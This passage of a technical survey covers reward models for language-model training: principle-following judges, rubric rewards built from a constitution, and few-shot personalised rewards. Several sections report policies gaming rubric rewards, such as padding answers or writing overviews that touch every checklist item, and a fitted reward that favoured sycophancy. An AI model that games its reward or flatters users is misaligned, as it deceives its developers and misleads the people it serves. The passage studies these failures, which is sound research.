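To test RewardAnything in practice, Yu and colleagues used it as the only source of reward when training another copy of Qwen3-8B. They supplied one new principle and 2,000 prompts from a safety dataset, with no answers or labels. Under this principle, the policy had to refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing safe ones, and make its refusals gentle, offering an alternative where possible. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the same prompts with rewards from a Skywork scalar model.

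They tested both policies on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 prompts that a chatbot should refuse. The policy trained with RewardAnything wrongly refused slightly fewer safe prompts than the original Qwen3-8B or the Skywork-trained policy. It still refused most unsafe prompts, and more of its refusals were constructive. GPT-4.1 also preferred its answers on MT-Bench.

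Here one paragraph of text replaced a new preference dataset, which is the benefit claimed for written principles. But the comparison gives RewardAnything an advantage, because the Skywork model was built for a general criterion and had not learned to reward gentle refusals. A harder test would have compared RewardAnything with GPT-4.1, or with Qwen3-8B without further training, judging answers by the same principle. RewardAnything was also trained on judgements from four models, including GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1's evaluation of the answers is not independent.

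### Writing and checking a principle

The wording of a principle can change the reward considerably. Yu and colleagues tested RewardAnything with eight principles on the hard pairs of RM-Bench. It was right on 82.5% of pairs when the principle asked only for accuracy, and on 81.6% when length could break a tie between equally accurate answers. It did notably worse when the principle gave accuracy and length equal weight.

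The principle "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" sometimes led to lower accuracy than "Good responses are preferred". Yu and colleagues suggest that listing goals without priorities leaves the model to resolve conflicts between them. A simpler explanation is that the wrong answer in these pairs is often the more detailed one, so including detail in the principle raises its score. RewardAnything may have correctly followed a poorly written principle.

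The researchers got better results from a principle with explicit rules, including one that a correct, concise answer always beats an incorrect, detailed one. That rule almost describes the hard pairs, and someone who didn't suspect a bias towards detail would have had no reason to write it. Written principles therefore share a weakness with the methods for correcting an existing reward model, which work only on biases the developer has already noticed. Sun and colleagues add that nobody can foresee every situation a policy will meet, and that principles can conflict in unexpected ways. Some preferences may also be hard to state.

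A developer can check a principle by comparing the resulting scores with human judgements. At the prices used earlier, three judgements on each of 400 pairs cost $1,560, compared with $39,000 for the 10,000 training pairs of one task, so a principle would remove most of the labelling cost. The developer should also keep some pairs aside for a final check, because with 400 pairs and an accuracy near 80%, the best of ten equally good wordings could by luck appear up to about 3 points better than it is.

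### Principles that the reward model writes

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the reward model write its own principles. Their system, DeepSeek-GRM, appeared in April 2025, two months before RewardAnything. It reads a question and its answers, writes principles that seem relevant, then criticises each answer against them and scores it from 1 to 10.

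A preliminary experiment shows the difficulty. The researchers had language models judge answers without principles, with principles the models had written themselves, and with a filtered set of principles. To make the filtered set, the researchers had GPT-4o write principles and score the answers four times for each question, then kept the principles that had led to the known correct choice. The table gives accuracy on two tests, one of difficult chat answers and one of instruction following.

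| Judge and test | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, chat | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, instructions | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B, chat | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, instructions | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

In three of the four cases, a model's own principles made almost no difference. We should expect this if a model learns nothing new about what the annotators wanted by writing its own principle. The filtered principles do contain new information, because the researchers used the correct answers to select them. Their improvement shows that useful principles exist, but it doesn't show that a developer could find them without those answers. Even with the filtered principles, GPT-4o gained less than 2 points. Gemma, a smaller Google model, gained more on chat, but its filtered principles came from GPT-4o, so part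 of that gain may come from the stronger model's help.

Liu and colleagues then used the filter in training. They fine-tuned Gemma on successful judgements sampled from existing generative reward models, leaving out questions that those models always got right. They followed this with reinforcement learning, in which a judgement earned +1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. The resulting model, DeepSeek-GRM, therefore learned to write principles that reproduce the choices in its training data. Its average accuracy on several benchmarks was 69.9%, compared with 67.5% when it wrote no principles.

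Writing principles makes the reasons for a score visible and may reduce some biases, but it helps less when a developer has a new criterion. DeepSeek-GRM would see the same battery question and the same two answers in both products, with nothing to indicate that the chatbot needs a principle about brevity. If the training data favoured detail, the principles it writes probably will too.

### A test with human labels

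Wang and colleagues also tested RewardAnything on their human-labeled benchmark, PrincipleBench, which uses seven principles, including clarity, accuracy, relevance and the absence of repetition. For each of its 487 pairs of answers, three annotators agreed that one answer satisfied the principle and the other did not.

| Reward model | PrincipleBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA scalar model that takes a principle | 91.6% |
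| NVIDIA Bradley-Terry model, with no principle | 89.5% |
| NVIDIA generative model that takes a principle | 83.8% |
| RewardAnything | 73.5% |

RewardAnything did much worse than a conventional reward model that had no access to the principle. Wang and colleagues suggest that generative reward models give too much weight to correctness because developers usually build them from models trained for mathematics and code. RewardAnything's results fit this explanation only partly, since it scored 78.1% on clarity but 61.7% on factual accuracy.

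The conditions were harder for RewardAnything in two ways. The NVIDIA models had trained on data from the same annotation project as the test, and a reward model usually does best on its own dataset. RewardAnything also had to choose the right answer in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25%. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so the order does not affect it. On another benchmark, JudgeBench, RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the correct answer came first, 65.1% when it came second, and 62.6% in both orders. This bias towards the first answer would matter in training, because a policy's answers have to be presented in some order.

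The Bradley-Terry model's high score also shows a limit of the test. Clarity, accuracy and relevance are virtues under almost any criterion, so the answer that satisfies the principle is usually the better answer overall. Using the principle added only 2.1 points, about ten pairs, which could be due to chance. RABench has a similar limit, because each list of answers is judged by a single principle. Neither benchmark measures whether a reward model reverses its ranking of the same two answers when the principle changes, as the battery example requires. The closest test is the experiment with differently worded principles, in which RewardAnything's choices did change with the wording.

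### What a written judgement costs

RewardAnything and DeepSeek-GRM write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they give a score. Wang and colleagues report that scalar models take under 0.1 seconds per comparison and generative ones take over 10 seconds. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, also reports that models need much more computation when they write a critique first.

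RewardAnything saves some of this time by judging a whole list at once. Comparing ten answers in pairs takes up to 45 judgements, while RewardAnything needs only one, longer judgement. DeepSeek-GRM instead takes more time, because it judges the same answers repeatedly. Adding up the scores from 32 judgements raised its average accuracy from 67.9% to 71.0%, and using a second reward model to discard poor judgements raised it to 72.8%. Liu and colleagues concede that generative models are much less efficient than scalar ones and that this hinders their large-scale use during reinforcement learning.

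But the computing is cheap compared with human labels. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, a judgement that takes ten seconds on one GPU costs about half a cent. One judgement for each of the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning dataset would cost about $170. In the twenty-task budget, a new dataset and reward model cost $68,000 per task, which would buy about 12 million judgements. Larger judges need several GPUs, so the same money would buy fewer.

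Delay is often the bigger problem. The policy cannot learn from an answer until its reward arrives, so slow judgements can leave expensive hardware idle. A chatbot that uses best-of-N sampling would make each user wait at least ten seconds longer.

### Scalar models that take a principle

The NVIDIA scalar model avoids most of this delay. Wang and colleagues started from about 40,000 prompts, each with two answers and paragraphs of written feedback from human annotators. This feedback contains the reasons that, according to Yu and colleagues, most preference datasets leave out. A language model turned the feedback into short principles, each with a verdict, such as "code readability: no". The researchers kept a principle only when every annotator of an answer mentioned something similar. This left about 33,000 examples with 1,414 different principles.

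The reward model learns to say whether an answer satisfies a principle. Its reward is

log P(Yes) − log P(No),

where P is the probability that it gives to each word. If it gives "Yes" a probability of 90%, the reward is 2.2, and at 50% the reward is 0. It needs to generate only one token, and it scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers has no effect.

The clearest evidence on whether stated reasons reduce bias comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared several versions that use the same prompts and answers. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench.

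| Version | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model, with no principle | 89.2% | 64.2% |
| Trained on one principle, helpfulness | 85.3% | 72.2% |
| Trained on many principles, tested with accuracy only | 85.3% | 79.6% |
| Trained on many principles, tested with one chosen for each category | 85.5% | 80.5% |

Accuracy rose by 16.3 points on hard pairs but fell by 3.7 points on easy ones, where the correct answer also has the more attractive style. About half of the improvement on hard pairs came from training on yes-or-no judgements of helpfulness, and most of the rest came from training on many principles and then asking about accuracy. Choosing a principle for each category added only 0.9 points. A developer could therefore use this training to reduce bias even for a product whose criterion never changes.

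Choosing principles mattered more on JudgeBench, where it raised accuracy from 70.9% to 76.3%. For reasoning problems, the researchers used the principle "ethical compliance", which scored 74.5%, compared with 69.4% for the principle of accuracy of information. Ethics has little to do with solving a logic puzzle, so the gain may come partly from trying different principles on the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues also trained a policy, Qwen3-32B, with their generative version, which writes out its reasoning before answering yes or no. The policy's score on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when trained with the Bradley-Terry model. The two reward models differ in their use of both written reasoning and principles, so the comparison can't show which difference produced the larger gain.

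*AdaPRA* (2026) names RewardAnything as its closest precedent but applies written criteria to longer tasks. Its reward model evaluates the many steps an AI agent takes in a data-science project, and the files the agent produces, instead of a single answer. The model takes a rubric as input and can revise it.

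## Rubrics, and preferences that are hard to put into words

When a principle includes both accuracy and detail, how much each counts depends on the reward model. A rubric instead lists separate, checkable items, each with a weight fixed in advance. A language model judges an answer on each item, and a program combines the judgments into one reward.

### From a list of items to a reward

In the usual version, the judge gives each item a score s of 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted average:

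reward = (w1 × s1 + w2 × s2 + ...) / (w1 + w2 + ...).

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many items the rubric has.

Suppose a developer writes three items for the battery question and uses them for both products. The table shows the scores of the short answer, the detailed answer and the padded short answer.

| Item | Short | Detailed | Padded | Weight for the chatbot | Weight for the research assistant |
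|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a remedy that works | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains why the phone can switch off with charge left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Takes no more than three sentences | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

With the chatbot's weights, the short answer gets 0.9 and the detailed one 0.6. With the research assistant's weights, the two rewards swap. The padded answer gets 0.5 in both products and comes last, as it should. The developer changed the criterion by adjusting two weights, and the judge's scores remain valid for both products.

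A weighted average also lets an answer make up for failing one item by satisfying others. A two-sentence explanation with no remedy would score 0.5 in both products, the same as the padded answer, which at least solves the problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a route to reward hacking, because a policy can skip a critical item and recover the reward from easier ones. One alternative is to give credit for a group of items only if the answer satisfies all of them.

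Developers can set the weights by hand. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts items into four classes and gives a weight of 1.0 to essential items, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to pitfalls that the answer should avoid. These weights are a judgement about priorities, and the method does not test them against what users prefer.

The other option is to fit the weights to preference labels with the Bradley-Terry model, using the weighted sum as the reward. Suppose judges choose the short answer over the detailed one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and over the padded one 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2. The short and padded answers differ only on brevity, so brevity has a weight of 2. The detailed answer also loses those 2 points for brevity but trails by only 1, so explanation has a weight of 1. These comparisons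 can't determine the remedy's weight, because all three answers contain one. Fitting a few weights takes far fewer labels than training a whole reward model, but any bias in the labels carries over to the weights.

### A constitution turned into 329 items

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, applied the fitted approach to a very long criterion. They started from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Claude Opus 4.7 divided the text among several copies of itself, and each copy turned its part into rubric items. Each item contains a quotation from the constitution, a definition of one behaviour, a scale with a description of each level, and notes for the judge.

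They then revised the items over several rounds so that each covered a single behaviour and a higher score meant more of it. For example, they replaced an item on political balance with two that measure how fully an answer develops left-leaning and right-leaning arguments, because a single balance score could not separate an answer that argues both sides from one that argues neither. They also dropped behaviours that a judge can't detect from one answer, such as deliberate underperformance.

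The finished rubric has 329 items, about 60% of which concern being helpful or avoiding harm. Most items rarely distinguished one answer from another in the experiments, so Gaebler and colleagues used only 89.

Sycophancy needed its own scoring method because praise may be deserved. The judge therefore gets a new answer to the same request with the user's opinion removed, and scores how far the original answer's verdict shifted from the new one towards what the user wanted to hear. A related item, "performative independence", measures shifts in the opposite direction.

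To get preference labels, the researchers gave a language model the full constitution and several answers to a prompt, and asked which answer best followed the constitution. They removed that answer and asked again until they had a complete ranking. They fitted the 89 weights to about 800 such rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to lists. In this model, an answer's chance of being picked next is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best one comes first 67% of the time and the middle one then beats the last 73% of the time, so this order has a probability of 49%.

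They did all this separately for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored the items, ranked the answers and later served as the policy.

Gaebler and colleagues don't report how accurately the fitted reward predicts new rankings, so we can't tell whether it is more accurate than an ordinary reward model. They compare how the two kinds of model rank the same answers. On prompts that set helpfulness against harmlessness, the rubric rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with five ordinary reward models about as closely as those models agreed with each other. For GPT-OSS, the correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was also lower in their tests of political views, sycophancy and discrimination. Even high agreement would not prove accuracy, because the five ordinary models include Skywork models that Fein and colleagues found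 to be biased.

The researchers then changed selected weights, chose the highest-scoring answer to each training prompt from a fixed set, and fine-tuned the policy on those answers. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering it on liberal ones moved all three policies' answers to the right, even on political topics left out of training. Raising the weight on helpfulness made answers more helpful but also more harmful. Changing the political weights had little effect on how helpful or harmful the answers were, and changing the helpfulness weight had little effect on their political leaning.

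These results count against premise 4, the claim that each task needs its own comparisons and reward model. Each new setting required fine-tuning the policy again, but no new preference labels. However, the judge scores one item at a time, so each answer takes 89 judgements, and Gemma alone produced about 2.35 million scores in the project.

### A positive weight on sycophancy

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, and Gemma had its full text while ranking the answers. Even so, the sycophancy weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, so the resulting reward gave higher scores to answers slanted towards the user's opinion. Optimising a model for this reward can make that slant much stronger. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

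All three models were given the same constitution, so the difference must come from the models. One explanation is that Gemma favours agreement when it judges answers, whatever its instructions say. This would fit the preference for sycophantic answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in other language models. Alternatively, because the reward is a weighted sum of 89 correlated items, the weight on sycophancy could reflect something that no item measures. For example, if warmer answers ranked higher and were also more sycophantic, sycophancy could get a positive weight even if Gemma did not favour it in itself. Either way, training a policy on this reward would encourage flattery.

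An ordinary reward model could contain the same incentive without anyone noticing. In a rubric the incentive is a number next to the word "sycophancy", and correcting it is the first of the paper's two defences against bias. Gaebler and colleagues subtracted a penalty:

new reward = fitted reward − c × σ × (sycophancy + performative independence).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the fitted reward. When c is 1, each point of sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 4 lowers the reward by one standard deviation. Penalising performative independence as well keeps the policy from learning to contradict users just to appear independent.

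As a test, each policy rated the same text out of five, once after a user said they liked it and once after a user said they disliked it. Larger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings for all three models. The policies had trained on feedback about poems and maths solutions, but the gap also shrank for written arguments. It did not disappear, partly because the judge's scores contain errors. Even an unlimited penalty selects only the answer with the lowest measured sycophancy, which may not be the least sycophantic one.

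Gaebler and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by constraining the signs of the weights. Weights on desirable behaviours could not be negative, and weights on undesirable ones could not be positive. They left the weights on the two items about political arguments unconstrained, since neither direction is right or wrong. For the other items, the labels determine how much each behaviour counts but can't reverse its direction.

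The researchers describe the results with the constraint as qualitatively similar, and the constrained rewards agreed with the ordinary reward models nearly as closely as the unconstrained ones did. When labels favour sycophancy, a constrained fit would normally stop at a weight of zero, so flattery is neither rewarded nor penalised. A policy that already flatters still needs an explicit penalty to unlearn the habit. The constraint also prevents weights from taking the wrong sign, which developers could otherwise use to detect a problem with the labels or the item.

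### Labels that favour a stereotype

The second defence is to give the reward model no way to represent the bias. Gaebler and colleagues tested this with a job recommendation task in which a model chooses between two occupations, one where at least 90% of workers are women and one where at most 10% are. They changed preference labels that went against the gender stereotype, with a probability raised in steps from 0 to 100%. They then fitted rubric rewards and ordinary reward models to the altered labels and fine-tuned policies on the answers that each reward selected.

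The policies trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotyped recommendations as the labels became more biased, and they did the same when recommending films. The policies trained with rubric rewards changed little, with or without sign constraints. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but no item records which gender benefits, so no weight can directly reward the stereotype.

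The setup of the comparison gave the rubric an advantage, however. The researchers fine-tuned the ordinary reward models on 400 comparisons from the job task alone. They fitted the rubric reward to 200 of those comparisons and about 600 unaltered rankings from the other tasks, which would have limited the effect of the biased labels. The direction of the result probably still holds, because a reward that can't distinguish the two genders can learn little from such labels. But the same restriction would also keep it from learning a good reason for a preference if no rubric item covered that reason.

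### Policies trained on rubrics

Gaebler and colleagues selected from a few prepared answers, so their policies could not search for answers that exploit the rubric. Other researchers have used rubrics in full reinforcement learning, where the policy can search for such answers.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, usually with a reference answer to work from. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In a smaller experiment, they trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested the resulting models on 1,000 others.

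| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge gives one overall score | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Scoring with a rubric beat a bare overall score by 8 points, and by 4 when both methods had a reference answer. Rubrics written by a model worked about as well as those written by physicians, but only when the model could draw on an expert's answer. A fixed list of generic items, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than rubrics written for individual prompts. In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score, weighing the items itself instead of using a formula. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics,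 which favours policies trained on rubrics.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment with everyday requests. A language model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions and rated the importance of every item from 0 to 100. Checklist scores determined which of two answers was preferred, and the policy was trained on these preferences with direct preference optimisation. Its score on InFoBench, a test of detailed instructions, rose from 78.1% to 84.1%, compared with 82.0% for the same training with a Skywork reward model. Checklists were the only source of feedback that improved results on all five benchmarks, although the Skywork model led to much better results on AlpacaEval.

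In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer it was supposed to give, since an overview can touch on every checklist item. So the researchers added an item to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly and without irrelevant material.

### When a policy games the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, studied such behaviour systematically in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific prompts, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They then had three leading models from different companies score the same answers on the same rubrics.

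At regular intervals, they calculated what share, by weight, of the items for which the policy had newly earned credit was rejected by all three reference judges. With the weak judge and medical prompts, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of an item, credited claims the answer never stated, or accepted material on the same general topic. Gunjal and colleagues had relied on the weak judge, so their policies may also have learned to exploit some of these mistakes.

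A stronger judge did not solve the other problem, which lay in the rubric itself. When the reference judges had the rubric, they preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

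Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the items reward. In a sample of 12,956 items, those that reward an answer for containing something accounted for 90.2% of the weight, while those that require a fact to be true, or something to be absent, accounted for 8.6%. It is easy to list the facts that an answer about chest pain should mention, but much harder to list all the ways it could mislead. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong.

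No person judged these answers, and the explanation is based on correlations. On HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians, the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training. But HealthBench also puts most of its weight on what an answer contains, so it could miss the same faults.

One proposed remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy's target keeps changing. It still can't penalise a fault that no rubric item mentions. Another, *RubricArmor* (2026), repairs defects in the rubric before training, which requires a person or model to recognise what is missing and put it into words.

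### How much of a preference fits into words

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* by Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) examines whether anyone could write the missing items. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements from seven domains: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. The researchers recorded decisions people had already made rather than asking anyone to compare texts. These decisions include which papers a conference accepted, which code a project adopted, which stories won prizes and which jokes received the most votes.

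One study compared three models on each of 42 prediction tasks. The first used only the results of programs, such as whether a code change breaks existing tests. The second also used scores from a language-model judge on written criteria, such as whether every step in a proof has a justification. The third, the "full" model, was a language model trained on the texts along with the scores.

They measured accuracy as the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one, so guessing gets 0.5. For votes on short stories from a Reddit forum, the criteria model reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria therefore reproduce

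(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

of what the full model can predict. Spangher and colleagues call the remaining 43% an articulability gap.

| Task or domain | Share that programs and written criteria reproduce |
|---|---|
| Coding, mathematics, law and journalism | At least 85% overall |
| Votes on jokes | About 85% |
| Paper prizes | 64% |
| Paper acceptances | 61% |
| Paper citations | 58% |
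| Crowd ratings of stories | 57% |
| Editors' lists of best stories | No gap |

The gap reached 28% on one coding task and 26% on one mathematics task. Programs alone reproduced between 13% and 80%, depending on the task. In mathematics, automatic correctness checks hardly predicted which answer the person who asked would accept. Written criteria such as brevity and complete reasoning predicted this better.

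The gaps were largest when crowds decided and smallest when experts picked a few winners, and they tended to grow with the number of judges. Preference datasets for reward models also pool many people's choices, although an annotator following guidelines has a different task from a reader voting for a story.

A gap could mean the researchers had missed some good criteria. They used four automatic methods to propose criteria, drew on more than 50,000 that people had written, and continued until new ones stopped helping. On the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised accuracy from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate it would level off at 0.668. The estimate uses a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species remain undiscovered. For example, if 20% of the latest proposals are new and together add 0.004 to accuracy, the criteria still to be found should add about 0.004 × 0.2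 / 0.8 = 0.001. Better wording, stronger judges and other ways of combining the scores didn't close the gaps either. But no expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an expert might think of criteria that automatic methods never propose.

### Taste or bias

A defender of rubrics could argue that part of what the full model adds may be bias. The full model learns from people's choices much as an ordinary reward model does, so it can pick up spurious features in the same way. On this view, a rubric should leave those features out.

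Spangher and colleagues anticipated the objection and searched for such features. They tested whether a feature reflects something outside the text, such as the time of posting, and whether it predicts the outcome only because a third factor affects both. Horror prompts, for example, might attract both first-person stories and more votes. They also had a language model judge whether each feature had anything to do with quality. To check these tests, they planted artificial clues, such as a footnote mark that appeared more often on popular jokes, and the tests detected all of them.

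To remove the spurious features, they deleted signatures, web links and automatic notices from the texts, compared texts within groups that shared a feature such as length, and subtracted from each model's score the part that the remaining features could predict.

The objection is partly right. On the story task, removing up to 70 spurious features lowered the full model's accuracy from 0.79 towards a limit of 0.73. If the criteria model's accuracy stayed at 0.668, the gap would fall from 43% to 27%. The true figure is probably higher, because the same correction also lowers the criteria model's accuracy. Spangher and colleagues give a range of 34 to 43%. A substantial gap remains, but a noticeable part of the full model's original advantage had nothing to do with story quality.

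The tests remove only spurious features that a person or program has identified. The gap is by definition whatever the listed features fail to explain, so the tests can't distinguish an unnamed bias from an unnamed virtue in what remains. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that they have only ruled out other explanations, and have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't state.

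The full model does predict people's choices better than the criteria model. When the two disagreed about which paper in a group had the most citations, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. When they disagreed about which maths answer had been accepted, it was right 1.4 times as often. However, a bias that the readers share would produce the same result. Citations partly measure attention, so a model that learned to recognise fashionable topics would predict citations well.

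Better evidence that some of the gap reflects quality comes from two people who examined texts that the full model rated highly and the criteria model did not. They most often noticed clear writing, a twist or a novel idea, which are all good reasons to prefer a text. Since these qualities have names, the harder part seems to be describing them well enough for a judge to recognise them. Novelty also depends on what else people have written, which the full model could learn from the training texts but a judge could not learn from a single story.

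Choosing answers by written criteria may gradually filter out these qualities. Spangher and colleagues had both models rank the same sets of stories and answers, most of them written by language models. The full model's top-ranked item averaged the 70th percentile in the criteria model's ranking, but the criteria model's top-ranked item averaged only the 60th percentile in the full model's. They did not train a policy on either ranking, so the effect under reinforcement learning is unknown.

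CreativePreferences contains no customer-service conversations, and a criterion such as brevity is easier to state than what makes a story good. To measure how much a rubric misses in customer-service conversations, a developer would need the large preference dataset that the rubric was supposed to replace, in order to train a full model on it and compare the two.

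## Learning a new preference from a few examples

Readers can pick the better of two stories even when they can't explain why it's better. Instead of collecting a full preference dataset, developers can give the reward model a few such comparisons from the new task or user and let it infer the criterion. At the earlier price of $1.30 per judgement, 50 pairs with three judgements each cost $195, compared with $39,000 for one task's training labels in the twenty-task budget. Checking the result on 400 other pairs would cost another $1,560.

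Fifty comparisons are far too few to retrain a whole language model. Researchers either use them to fit a few weights and leave the rest of the reward model unchanged, or put them in the model's input and change no parameters.

### A few weights on shared features

In a factored reward model, one network computes a small set of features for every answer, and each task or user has a short list of weights, w. The reward is

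reward = w · features = w1 × f1 + w2 × f2 + ...

A rubric has the same form, but people write its items. Here the network learns the features from many people's comparisons, and the features may have no obvious names. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) trains the features and weights together on comparisons tagged with each rater's anonymous code. For a new user, it freezes the features and fits only the weights, using ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

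Fisher information shows why a few dozen comparisons can be enough. If a feature has a weight of 1 and two answers differ by 1 on it, a comparison provides 0.2 units of information about that weight. The typical error in the estimated weight is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so it is about 1.0 after five comparisons, as large as the weight itself, and about 0.4 after thirty.

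Each comparison depends on the weights only through a weighted sum of the feature differences, so 30 comparisons can determine at most 30 independent combinations of weights. That is plenty for five weights, provided the pairs vary on all five features. In a network with a billion parameters, 30 comparisons would leave almost everything undetermined, and training could fit them all in many ways that give different predictions for the next pair.

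*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) describes a design between these extremes. It adjusts the reward model's parameters for each user by adding the product of two matrices, one shared by all users and one specific to that user. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer and a shared matrix with eight columns, this would reduce the number of parameters specific to each user from 16.8 million to 32,768, which is still far more than thirty comparisons can determine.

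Learning the shared features takes data from many people. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between a reward model's average loss on its training data and its average loss over the whole population. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.04 within one rater's comparisons and 0.01 between raters' averages. With 100 raters making 100 comparisons each, the limit is 0.043 at 95% confidence. With 10,000 raters making one comparison each, it is 0.006. Unlimited comparisons from the 100 raters would lower the limit only from 0.043 to 0.042, because those raters may not resemble everyone else.

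### Accuracy for new users

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested a factored reward model on people whose comparisons were not used to train its features. It took the internal representation of each answer from an existing Skywork reward model, trained a simple layer to turn it into features, and then fitted each new user's weights.

| Dataset | Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy of one reward model for everyone | Accuracy of LoRe |
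|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, with very diverse simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

Each simulated user in PersonalLLM scores answers by a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, so the assumption behind LoRe is true by construction. PRISM is the harder test because it contains real people's ratings, and a gain of 10 points from about four comparisons per person would be remarkable.

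Later experiments did not reproduce this result. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset, nearly the same number of users and the same source of internal representations. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) built all its reward models on a small Qwen model instead. The table shows accuracy on PRISM for new users.

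| Experiment by | One reward model for everyone | LoRe | The researchers' own new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | (LoRe) |
| Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

In both later experiments, LoRe did slightly worse than a model that ignores who the user is. Neither paper explains why this differs from the original result. All three groups found their own method best, which is common when researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. The results most safely support an accuracy gain of about a point on real users from a handful of comparisons.

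On the Reddit summaries, where each new user supplied 50 comparisons, LoRe beat the common model in both later experiments, but by 2 points or less. The raters were paid workers, and they may have disagreed less than PRISM's users did.

The two newer methods improve on LoRe by using what the model has learned about earlier users. Cai and colleagues use only two features and learn a good starting point for the weights. During training, they move the weights one small step from the starting point to better fit a user's examples, test the result on that user's other comparisons, and adjust the starting point and features to improve that result. They also give extra attention to users whom the model predicts badly. Even so, accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new PRISM users was only 37.9%, below chance. For some of those users, the low accuracy must have been bad luck, because each has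 few test comparisons, but the reward is clearly wrong for others, even though average accuracy across new users was 64.9%.

Lee and colleagues estimate a range of plausible preferences for each user instead of a single point. Each comparison gives an estimate with a variance, and estimates with lower variance count for more. If one comparison gives 2 with a variance of 1 and another gives 0 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 1.6 with a variance of 0.8. The method then compares this estimate with several typical preferences learned from earlier users and gives more weight to the closer ones.

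The method also makes less confident predictions when those typical preferences disagree. Suppose two of them have equal weight, and one favours answer A by 3 points while the other favours B by 1. The average gap of 1 would normally mean that A wins 73% of the time, but the method lowers this to 65%. On PRISM, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the common reward model. These errors matter in reinforcement learning because the size of a reward gap, as well as its direction, affects the policy.

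None of these accuracy figures shows that users would like the resulting policy. Bose and colleagues point out that the people in an old dataset aren't available to judge new answers, so researchers use language-model judges, which tend to favour majority tastes. Cai and colleagues did not train a policy, and they warn that a reward learned from a few narrow examples may be especially easy to hack.

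### Adding knowledge by merging models

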